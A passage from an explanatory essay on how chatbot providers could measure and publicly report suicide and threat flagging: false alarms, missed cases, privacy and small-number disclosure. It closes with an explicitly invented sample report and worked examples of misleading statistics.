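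False alarms are harder to measure. The simplest count is the number of flags that reviewers dismiss, but reviewers can be wrong too. A provider could have a second reviewer read a random sample without knowing the first decision. It could also ask the person concerned, though someone who wants the alerts to stop may deny a real danger.

Missed cases don't appear in the provider's records because nothing flagged them. Staff could look for them in a random sample of unflagged chats, but that means reading the private conversations of people who gave no cause for it. Asking users for permission would be fairer, but those who agree may write differently from those who refuse. Planted test conversations avoid the privacy problem, and outside researchers have already used them to test parental alerts, but invented teenagers may be more explicit than real ones.

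Measuring harm after an intervention requires following up with the person, ideally through an independent group. According to Mint, OpenAI argued internally that too many referrals could distress young people and their families when police arrive unannounced. A count of referrals can't show how often that happened, so a company that cites this distress as a reason to limit referrals should also collect evidence of it.

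### Objections to publishing

Readers can sometimes identify people from small numbers. If a provider reported a single police referral in Iceland, neighbours who had seen a police car might guess what had prompted the visit. If the provider left that figure blank but published the total and the figures for every other country, a reader could work it out by subtraction. The provider can combine small countries into regions, publish a band such as "1 to 9", or wait until several years of data are available. The band must be narrow enough to be informative. US rules limit OpenAI to reporting national-security requests as a range of 0 to 249, so readers can't tell whether it received none or 249.

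Companies may also worry that people will use the figures to avoid detection. That justifies withholding the exact phrases and scores that trigger a flag, and perhaps the hours when reviews of violent threats are slowest, but not overall error rates. In November 2026, OpenAI published results for new software that detects images of child sexual abuse, where evasion is a serious concern. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that the software cut the number of images needing review by 48% while finding roughly as many abusive ones. Flagged images were also about twice as likely to contain abuse. These gains are relative, and a share that doubles from 5% to 10% is still low, but they show that a company can discuss a sensitive classifier's errors in public.

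The strongest objection to publishing is that candour attracts blame. OpenAI's estimate produced headlines about a "staggering" crisis, while a company that published nothing gave reporters no figures to cover. Some of the users in OpenAI's estimate would have been suicidal whether or not ChatGPT existed. The size of a service also affects how bad its numbers look. According to HeadTopics, when the Southport Inquiry questioned Fishman about a list of attackers who had used AI, he replied that ChatGPT's frequent appearance was unsurprising because it is by far the most widely used chatbot.

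He may well be right, and figures per million users would help to show it. The best remedy for the unfairness is a common format that every large provider has to use, so that companies no longer benefit from withholding their figures. Until a law or an industry body creates one, regulators and journalists could at least ask the companies that don't publish for the same numbers.

A common reporting format could create bad incentives. If newspapers ranked companies by false alarms, a provider could improve its rank by flagging fewer people and missing more of those in danger. A provider ranked by the number of people "helped" could show the helpline to everyone. Publishing false alarms and missed cases together makes both tactics easier to spot.

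### A model report

The report below covers six months at Nora's fictional provider. At this stage, some users have named trusted contacts. All the numbers are invented. Each row shows a number of people, with each person counted once per row.

| Step | People | Out of | Share |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Used the chatbot | 10,000,000 | | |
| Flagged for suicide or self-harm | 60,000 | All users | 0.6% |
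| Flagged and really showed a crisis signal (estimate) | 30,000 | People flagged | 50% |
| Showed a crisis signal but not flagged (estimate) | 10,000 | All 40,000 who showed one | 25% |
| Saw the helpline | 59,400 | People flagged | 99% |
| Had a chat read by staff | 6,000 | People flagged | 10% |
| Had it read within an hour of the flag | 4,200 | People whose chats staff read | 70% |
| Judged to be at serious risk | 2,400 | People whose chats staff read | 40% |
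| Had a trusted contact alerted | 480 | People judged at serious risk | 20% |
| Contact confirmed seeing the alert within an hour | 240 | People with an alert | 50% |
| Answered a survey a month later | 120 | People with an alert | 25% |
| Said the alert had helped | 66 | People who answered | 55% |
| Said it had made things worse | 24 | People who answered | 20% |

Both estimates come from samples. Independent checkers read the chats of 1,000 flagged people and found a crisis signal in half of them. They also read the chats of 20,000 consenting people the software hadn't flagged and found 20 with a crisis signal. At that rate, about 10,000 of all unflagged users would have one, but with only 20 cases the true number could be anywhere from about 6,000 to 15,000. The report should include that range and note that people who refused to take part may differ from those who agreed.

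The software flagged 30,000 of the 40,000 people who showed a crisis signal. If 99% of those flagged saw the helpline, it reached about 74% of the people who needed it. From the same table, the provider could truthfully advertise that "99% of people we flagged saw a helpline", which many readers would take to mean that nearly everyone in crisis was offered help.

A provider could truthfully say that most people who answered its survey found its alerts helpful. But the 66 people who said so are only 14% of the 480 whose contacts got an alert, and nobody knows how the 360 who didn't answer fared. The share harmed would be 80% if the alert had made things worse for all 360, and 5% if it had harmed none of them. Neither extreme is likely, but a provider with answers from a quarter of the people can't rule out much in between. It should try to reach more of them before it claims success.

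Comparisons between periods can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the provider sends 720 alerts in the next six months, an increase of 50%, while the number of people with a trusted contact doubles from one million to two million. The rate has fallen from 4.8 to 3.6 alerts per 10,000 of those people. A reporter who looked only at the total might conclude that more users are in danger, and the company might conclude that its software has improved. The lower rate could mean that users are healthier or that reviewers can't keep up, and the waiting times would help to show which.

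Nora would probably be most interested in the row for people whose chats staff read. Of those 6,000 people, 3,600 were not at serious risk. The provider can defend reading their chats as necessary to find the other 2,400, but users need both numbers in the report to judge whether they accept that.

Threats against other people need a separate table because they can lead to a police referral. The table should trace each case from the flag to the referral to what the police did, including visits where they found no danger. The provider often won't know the result, since the police may not share it. The provider should then report the number of these cases as "unknown" so that readers don't count them as successes.
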